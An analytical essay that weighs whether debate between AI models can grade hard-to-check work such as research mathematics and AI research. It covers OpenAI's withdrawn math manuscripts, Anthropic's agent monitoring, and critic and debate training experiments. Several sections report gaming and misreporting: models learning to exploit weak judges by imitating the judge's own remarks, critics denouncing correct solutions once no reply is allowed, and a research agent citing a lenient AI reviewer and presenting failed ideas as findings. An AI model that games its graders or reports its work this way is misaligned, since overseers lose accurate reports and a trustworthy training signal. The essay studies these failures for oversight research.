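
In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Eight months later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscripts came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

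Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If each of the 372 groups of manuscripts has one main result, about 216 results had no Lean proof. A referee who spent a week on each would need more than four years to check them.

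Training would require far more checking than publication does. If a model made eight attempts at each of the 4,000 problems, graders would have 32,000 proofs to read. At a week each, a single pass through the problems would take more than 600 years of expert work.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but they are only the ones in which somebody quickly noticed a fault. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain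 errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A referee in his position can't say whether the proof is wrong. In late October OpenAI claimed a further result, on the equations of Yang-Mills theory in physics, with a 1,147-page proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, and the committee wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

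This evidence shows that a model can now produce mathematics faster than people can referee it, but not that OpenAI needed human referees to train the model. The manuscripts came from an evaluation, and a model may learn to write research-level proofs from easier problems whose answers a program can check.

In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought that long proofs would be a bottleneck for reinforcement learning, because "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". The following month, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* took the result as a sign that OpenAI had found a more general method than expert feedback at every step. This gives some support to the view that debate is absent because it failed, since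 a shortage of human graders did not stop the model from learning to write proofs. But OpenAI did not disclose the training details, so outsiders can't tell whether model judges or critics replaced the missing experts.

### Research that only its experts could grade

In AI research, a correct argument is only part of what makes a paper good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

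The agent did all of the engineering without help, except that the researchers fixed a bug in its software. But it failed on judgement, testing its most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropping them when they did not work at once, and presenting the failures as findings. In one paper it tried a few signals inside a model, found them useless, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

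The graders easily saw what was wrong, so this result doesn't suggest that AI research has passed beyond human understanding. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and grading took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

Cheaper human review is much less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Training on these verdicts would partly reward luck. Such papers are therefore hard to check in the sense that matters for debate, even though the right expert can check them.

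The agent could also ask AI reviewers for comments, and the way it used them suggests that rewarding an agent based on such comments is risky. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were far harsher. In both runs the agent gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in its final report. When reviewers attacked the design of an experiment, the agent usually narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of designing a better one. Debate could encourage the same habit, because a sufficiently cautious claim is hard to refute even if it is worth little.

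Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Models stronger than Opus 4.8 have since appeared. If they write better papers, experts will probably need longer to find what is wrong, because subtle mistakes are harder to find than bad designs.

### Who reviews the work at Anthropic

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading work when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The exact percentage deserves less trust than the upward trend because Anthropic made the estimate itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate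 AI-generated work.

Supervision has not become easier at the same pace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review now limits how fast Anthropic can work. About 30,000 agents are active at once on its most-used internal platform. Each week, an automated system flags some 100,000 records of their work for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

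This monitoring checks for dangerous behaviour rather than poor research, and staff see the agents' results in other ways, so the figures can't show how much research nobody reads. They do show that models already select which flagged cases a person will look at.

The rise from under 1% to 26% is the best available evidence that the need for grading is growing, though it measures work rather than training tasks. A company that delegates research to a model will want the model to get better at it, and will then need a way to grade the model's work. Tests can grade much of the code, but they can't show whether an experiment was worth running.

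### The weak judge is already a model

In training with human feedback, the reward comes from raters who often spend only a few minutes on each answer, not from skilled people with plenty of time. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that when evaluators are short of time, training on their approval can teach a model to convince them without making it more often correct. Kenton and colleagues cite the finding as evidence that human feedback can reward convincing answers that are factually wrong. This doesn't require a superhuman model, since the evaluators might have caught many of the errors with more time, but the model learned from judgments they made in limited time.

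With AI feedback, the grader is another model, often chosen because it is cheap enough to run on every answer. Kenton and colleagues think a developer could naturally use its previous model to train the next one, but they don't report that Google or anyone else trains released models this way. If developers do this, the grader will usually be weaker than the model it grades.

Even a judge that starts out equal to the model it grades can fall behind if it stays fixed while the model learns. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the mathematics problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge. The problems resembled those of a competition for American school students, so many people could still have graded the stronger model's answers.

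Self-grading, as in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, avoids this gap because the judge improves along with the author. But the judge may still be weaker in practice if it gets less time. If a developer spends three hours of computing on an answer, spending another three on the grade would double its bill. If it allows the judge only five minutes, the judge has to find a mistake in that time that the author missed in three hours.

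A laboratory deciding whether to use debate learns more by comparing the model in training with the judge that actually grades it than with the world's best expert. By this comparison, judges need help long before models surpass people, so the laboratory has no reason to wait for superhuman answers before it reconsiders debate. It can measure now whether its judge makes mistakes that training exploits, by having experts regrade a sample of answers at several points during a run.

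The same argument weakens the excuse that laboratories neglected debate because superhuman answers were rare. AI feedback dates from 2022, so weak judges have been grading models for about four years. During that time, a critic might have exposed those judges' errors on fairly ordinary tasks.

The argument that debate came too early is still partly right, because the models of 2023 were also too weak to be useful debaters. That weakness explains debate's absence from training better in the early years than in the later ones, when debaters had improved a great deal.

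Laboratories below the frontier could also replace a poor judge with a stronger model. This supports the view that debate failed, since it means weak judges existed and laboratories had a simpler way to handle them.

### What keeps answers checkable

Formal proof is the strongest reason to think that the number of hard-to-check tasks might not keep growing. When a model translates a proof into Lean, a program can do the checking that once needed a referee, and the translation is getting easier. OpenAI reported that its claimed solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to find and 17 hours to formalise and verify. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results whose proofs the staff helped to formalise, and the staff take responsibility for the results' correctness. If models can soon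 formalise most of their own proofs, mathematics will need debate less in 2027 than it did in 2025, even though the mathematics will be harder.

A Lean proof certifies only the statement written in Lean, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement means what the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may well be correct, but a reader who trusted the paper's reasoning because of the Lean check would have been mistaken. In training, a reward from Lean would encourage true theorems, but another grader would have to judge the quality of the explanation.

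Programs can check some parts of empirical research too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. But research can be reproducible and still be poor. The experts rejected the papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agent even though it supplied code that reproduced every result in them.

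Those rejections and the withdrawn mathematics manuscripts are also evidence that experts still catch failures. This is reassuring for important results, which can attract many careful readers. The sign error came to light within a day of publication, when mathematicians around the world were looking at the manuscripts. An ordinary answer in a training run gets no such attention, and training may have rewarded the same mistake thousands of times before an expert finds it.

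Better judges are a more serious challenge to the case for debate, because every new model can also grade. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, which suggests that a stronger judge should slow this exploitation. The need for debate therefore depends on whether judges improve as fast as the models they grade. If a laboratory always grades with its previous model and each generation improves by a similar amount, the gap between judge and model never closes. But the gap could stay small for years if the laboratory grades with its newest model and allows it enough time.

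Judging research may also be easier for models than doing it. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agent's own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it mixed fatal objections with minor complaints, so the agent gave both equal weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning, and no opponent would be necessary.

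They couldn't tell whether this reviewer was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which called one of OpenAI's high-profile mathematical results a "serious hallucination". Without an independent check of the proof, we can't know whether that verdict was right. A fair test would give AI reviewers a mix of sound papers, obviously bad ones, and convincing ones with a serious flaw that experts had already identified. If the reviewers told them apart about as well as the experts did, laboratories could grade a good deal of research without debate.

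## What critics do for a judge before any training

Debate's reputation for mixed results comes mostly from inference-only tests, which cost far less than training. These tests also check whether an opponent's arguments help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones, as debate training requires.

### From stories to code

The first tests used hard questions about short stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, then gave human judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had judged the best alternative to the correct one. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the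 story and extracts chosen by the writers, and 71.7% with the story, the extracts and the arguments.

The writers had not replied to each other, which is much of the point of a debate, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

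The results improved when researchers hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges who heard student debaters were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy, so adding an opponent made no detectable difference.

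In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clear gain from model debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Model judges were right 48% of the time unaided, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time, respectively. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

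In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. But Elasky and colleagues, reviewing this work two years later, describe debate's gains as weak or absent where the judge could see all the information it needed.

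### Why it matters what the judge can see

A debater can help a judge who hasn't read a story by quoting the sentence that shows, for example, whether a captain lied about his fuel. The judge then answers correctly without getting better at weighing arguments, and a search tool that found the same sentence might have helped as much. If the judge can already see the whole problem, the critic can help only by noticing or working out something the judge missed.

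The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues fits this explanation, because the extracts raised accuracy by about five points and adding the arguments did not raise it further. The mistakes that Michael and colleagues catalogued also fit it. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

However, judges did better after debates even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants, so the opponent did more than add text. Debate helped because the honest debater could show the judge the passage that the dishonest one had left out. This would be useful in training whenever the judge can't read all the material, as with summaries of very long documents. It is much weaker evidence that debate would help with a proof or a program that the judge can read from start to finish.

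The design of consultancy also favoured debate. In all three of the later studies, researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time, however well the consultant knew the subject. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human approval, but acknowledged that a model trained on approval may be right more than half the time. A consultant that picks its own answer is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

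### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. Their judges saw the full problem and the proposed answer, and their consultants defended answers they had chosen themselves. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matched the correct grid exactly.

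The judge's performance is measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. For correct answers, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's approved answers that were correct and R is the share of correct answers that it approved. Macro-F1 averages this with the same quantity for incorrect answers. Ordinary accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of answers are correct, that judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

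The table gives the share of problems each model could solve alone and how many points debate gained over consultancy.

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Macro-F1 gain | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 | 10.9 |
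| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs. The small differences for the last two could be due to chance, although the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of about three points.

In a comment under the researchers' post, Julian, who had called the method a scaffolded grader, suspected that macro-F1 was biased towards debate, since a judge scores higher on it by dividing its verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied with the accuracy figures, which still show gains for the same three pairs, though smaller ones.

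The gain from debate also depended on the judge's prompt. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen pair's judge a simpler prompt, it did better without a critic than it had before, and debate's macro-F1 gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

For all three pairs that gained, the rate at which the judge approved wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. That is the most useful kind of improvement for training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. At least on code, the gain came from more than giving the judge extra text to read. When a second consultant replaced the critic, the larger Qwen pair did a statistically insignificant 2.1 points better than with ordinary consultancy, and the smaller pair did 5.6 points worse.

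### When a critic knows better than the judge

The judge's own ability does not explain which pairs gained from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of its problems and did not gain. The fact that models are better at checking answers than at producing them does not explain it either, because this was true of all five pairs.

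Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that do match the split. One is that the critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when reading the answer alone. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so neither critic could help its judge much.

The other condition is that the judge must check what the critic claims. The researchers reviewed the written reasoning behind correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairs that gained, it had done so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once it had an argument to summarise. It worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one.

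These conditions are plausible, but the researchers identified them from the same five pairs the conditions are meant to explain. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so it is impossible to tell from these pairs whether one matters more than the other. A much stronger test would be to measure both conditions in new pairs and predict the results before running the debates.

The successful judges also may not have been checking very carefully. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues rewrote their post and said that judges were probably just "rubber stamping" the critic's view. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop must come from question difficulty, since critics tend to get harder questions wrong. But in the pairs that gained, the judge's overall score was also within three points of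 the critic's. If a judge mostly copies its critic, a laboratory could use the critic's grade and leave out the judge.

A further experiment comes close to testing that. The researchers gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to the 122B model that had debated, instead of the 35B judge. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt together, the advantage was 1.9 points, which could have been chance. A stronger judge without a critic achieved most of the improvement that the critic had given the weaker judge.

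### The choice of baseline and answer key

AI feedback involves no consultant, so consultancy may be the wrong comparison. In the three pairs that gained, debate also beat a judge reading the answer alone, by 15 to 19 points under the original prompts, so the main results hold with that comparison too.

Elasky and colleagues later added three pairs on mathematics and counted two of them as successes. In one of those two, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it read only the answer. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's speeches lowered the judge's score. A laboratory using AI feedback without a critic would have gained nothing by adding one.

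Faulty answer keys can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, Elasky and colleagues found that after debate, judges approved 90% of the programs that the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. They traced this to errors in the benchmark. One problem asked for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test marked them wrong. In an audit, the researchers flagged a problem with the instructions or tests in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

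The audit casts doubt on that bad result for debate. But the researchers also tried many benchmarks before choosing the ones they reported. Bad labels and overly easy tasks are good reasons to drop a benchmark, but a method looks better when its supporters check its failures more closely than its successes.

### Selecting arguments as a stand-in for training

Elasky and colleagues measured how well a judge grades a fixed set of answers. In training, the answers change in response to the grades. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a debate research group, found a way to imitate some of this without training anything, by generating many answers and critiques and selecting the ones that do best with the judge.

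For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge reads each exchange and gives a probability that the solution is correct. The critic's side then favours the critiques that lower this probability most, and the proposer's side favours the solutions that keep the highest probability after criticism. The researchers check whether the favoured solutions are correct.

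The method calculates the result of drawing n solutions at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeping the one that scored highest. A larger n makes the selection stronger. A solution ranked r out of 50, where 50 is the best, is chosen with probability (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ. With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance. With n = 10, the top solution's chance rises to about 18%. Training similarly makes high-scoring solutions more likely.

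A critic can change which solution is selected. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution a score of 0.8 and a correct one 0.6, so the wrong one is selected. Now suppose the judge scores each solution twice more, with a different critique each time. One critique of the wrong solution contains a counterexample and lowers its score to 0.1, while the other misses the flaw and lowers it only to 0.7. The critiques of the correct solution lower its score to 0.55 and 0.5. The wrong solution now averages 0.4 and the correct one 0.525, so the correct one is selected. A stronger critic that always used its most damaging critique would not change the choice here, because the scores would be 0.1 and 0.5.

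Arcadia Alignment got similar results on 28 questions, which were a mix of coding problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. A full set of exchanges took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500 a question, plus $3 for the judging. All 28 questions would cost roughly $14,000 at that rate, which is one reason there were so few.

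On the coding problems, stronger selection without a critic produced solutions that the judge rated higher but that were correct less often, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and a rebuttal again helped. On the Lean proofs, a critic reduced exploitation of the judge, but a rebuttal made the chosen proofs less accurate while persuading the judge more often.

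The researchers also tested whether the proposer could do as well by thinking for longer. They let it use as many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the coding problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques, however, had no detectable effect on accuracy overall. It helped on five of the ten coding problems, where the stronger critiques were the ones that worked out a counterexample correctly. On another problem, even the best critic could not find a counterexample, and selecting for persuasive critiques lowered accuracy. With so few questions and so much noise, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

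According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, whereas choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on coding problems with a rebuttal. A single critique can be unusually good or bad by chance, and averaging evens this out without any contest between the two sides.

### Whether rebuttals are worth having

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals had no measurable value. In the pairs that gained from debate, judges gave the same verdict with rebuttals as without 94% to 99% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, even when the debaters had been trained to win. But Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped on two of its three kinds of task.

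The critics' instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, so a proposer with a correct answer often had nothing to rebut. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede and, to save money, didn't let it test objections in private reasoning before making them. Such a critic has to attack even correct answers, and the proposer needs a way to show that the attack is wrong. If this explanation is right, rebuttals matter most in the adversarial form of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, and testing a cooperative form will understate the value of rebuttals.

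### What a laboratory could conclude

All these results are compatible with the view that simpler methods beat debate. The benefit in both 2026 studies came mainly from prompting a model to write a critique and showing that critique to the judge. A laboratory can do that without training an opponent, using one extra model call per answer, or a few if it averages several critiques. If it has a better judge, it may not need the critique.

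The results also give some support to the view that debate came too early. Model debaters made no detectable difference in 2023 but clearly helped judges in 2024. In 2026, critics helped where they were clearly better than the judge, even when nothing was hidden from the judge. The gain from debate also shrank when the judge improved, as the argument from headroom predicts. But the models, tasks and judges all differed between these years, so the results don't show a clear trend.

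The result with the upgraded Qwen judge is some evidence against this view. Debate gained about two to three points in that experiment, where the critic and judge were equally able, as they are when a laboratory lets its newest model grade itself. The larger gains require a judge weaker than its critic, and a laboratory would do better to upgrade such a judge unless it had a reason of cost or trust to keep it.

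None of this settles what would happen in training, because a rare trick hardly affects the results of a test without training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a trick that always fools both critic and judge, while the judge approves ordinary answers half the time. In a test on 1,000 questions, the trick would cause about one extra mistake. But suppose each round of training makes every kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the judge approves it. The ratio of trick answers to ordinary ones then doubles each round, and after ten rounds about half of all answers use the trick.

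Arcadia Alignment's method can detect only part of this danger. It selects among answers to one question at a time, so it can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on the next. Neither a prompted critic nor a frozen grader can adapt to such a trick. An opponent that is also being trained might learn to expose it, but might also learn to make correct answers look wrong, in which case a single critique would have been better.

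## What happens when models are trained by debate

Researchers have published only a few experiments in which debaters learn from the judge's verdicts. The early ones, in 2023 and 2024, measured whether training made the judge more accurate. Experiments in 2026 measured whether the model's own answers improved, which a laboratory would care about more.

### Small gains for the judge

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two copies of a fine-tuned Claude 2 each argued for one of the two possible answers to a question about a story the judge couldn't see. Each wrote a single argument without reading the other's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. The reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, so one side gained what the other lost.

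Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and possible answers stayed at about 67%. But Anthropic was training the judge as well as the debaters, using questions with known answers. Each accuracy figure covers the same range of debaters, so the gain came from a better judge. For any given judge, stronger debaters made no clear difference.

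Arnesen, Rein and Michael raised a judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points by training only the debaters (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts and then left unchanged. At each turn they sampled two speeches, played out the debate from both, and trained the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. When they trained a consultant to persuade the same judge with no opponent, accuracy did not rise.

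By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debaters' tactics also worked on a judge they had never trained with. Their win rates with this judge and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant, which suggests that the consultant had learned what persuaded the training judge specifically.

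Most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both cases, and the debaters' replies to each other added little. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time when they read two consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's speech.

In both experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. This design can show whether training helps a judge choose between answers, but not whether it teaches a model to give better answers.

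### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) let the proposer choose its own answer, in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B working on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another. Wells and colleagues compared debate with AI feedback and with verifiable rewards.

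With the weak judge, debate improved the proposer's accuracy more than AI feedback did but less than verifiable rewards. With the equal judge, the methods gave similar results. That judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add, as expected from the headroom argument.

However, the critic also learned to attack everything. In the longer format, where the proposer replies to the critique and the critic then speaks last, the critic often agreed with the solution at first and denounced it once the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge was swayed by the strong language. After the first 50 steps, its verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. The same thing happened with the equal judge, but more slowly.

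The proposer kept improving anyway. This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the critic's attacks lower the score of a correct solution from 0.9 to 0.3 and the score of a wrong one from 0.5 to 0.1. The judge rejects both, but the correct solution still scores higher. The proposer stops learning only if the attacks make correct and wrong solutions score the same.

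These results are suggestive at best. The researchers ran each method once and worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for AI feedback. They also limited each turn to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think artificially weakened a model that could otherwise have solved most of the problems from the start. But a run of 100 steps cost only about $250, so others could afford to repeat the experiment.

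*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a clearer failure. Guan and Hou trained a version of debate in which the proposer breaks its claim into smaller claims, the critic gives each one a probability, and the proposer picks the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong. The models exploited the critic's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing, rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what ideal players would do and what training finds, and they deny that the models' small size is the whole explanation. But size is hard to rule out, because their debaters had only 1 billion parameters and the critic sometimes failed even to state a valid probability before training.

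### The Google DeepMind experiment

The best evidence for debate training comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One model played both debaters under different instructions. It wrote a solution as the proposer, then a short critique of that solution as the critic, and could reason privately before each turn.

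The judge then voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With AI feedback, the same judge voted eight times on the solution alone. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress, except in the run with verifiable rewards.

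They tracked the proposer's accuracy on problems outside the training set, and also how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. For the verdicts they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, FP is the number of wrong answers it approves, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge approves 630 of the right ones and 90 of the wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is 0.61. The model then learns to be more convincing without getting more answers right, and the judge approves 690 right answers and 240 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.93,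 but the coefficient falls to 0.33.

Something similar happened with AI feedback. The model learned to add remarks imitating the judge to its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The proposer did not learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

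This result weakens the argument that a laboratory could get the same protection by collecting more verdicts. The judge in the AI feedback runs already had eight votes, and the model still learned to exploit it, as one would expect if the votes shared the same weaknesses. Two other simple remedies did worse than ordinary AI feedback. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the model exploited it faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply.

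Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with AI feedback and 77.3% with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards show roughly what the model could achieve with a perfect grader, so Kenton and colleagues express debate's gain as a share of the gap between AI feedback and that level:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The 45% is uncertain because it rests on four debate runs, three AI feedback runs and one run with verifiable rewards. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that one run had peaked a point higher, and 57% if it had peaked a point lower. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than AI feedback's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

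### Why holding the peak matters more than two points

A two-point gain would hardly justify a more complicated training method. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell with AI feedback.

On a hard-to-check task, a laboratory can't see when accuracy peaks, and the reward it can see keeps rising afterward, so it has reason to keep training. The 72.6% for AI feedback is the accuracy of a model that the researchers chose using an answer key. If a laboratory without an answer key stopped training after accuracy had fallen ten points, debate's advantage would be about twelve points instead of two.

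Experts could look for the peak by regrading samples of answers, but small declines are expensive to detect. Suppose accuracy falls by three percentage points from 72.6%. If experts grade n answers at each of two stages of training, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.4/n). They would need to grade around 1,800 answers at each stage for the fall to be twice the standard error. If the answers were research papers that cost $3,000 each to assess, as in the earlier example, grading would cost more than $5 million a stage. A collapse in accuracy would cost much less to detect, but the laboratory would have wasted some of its training by then.

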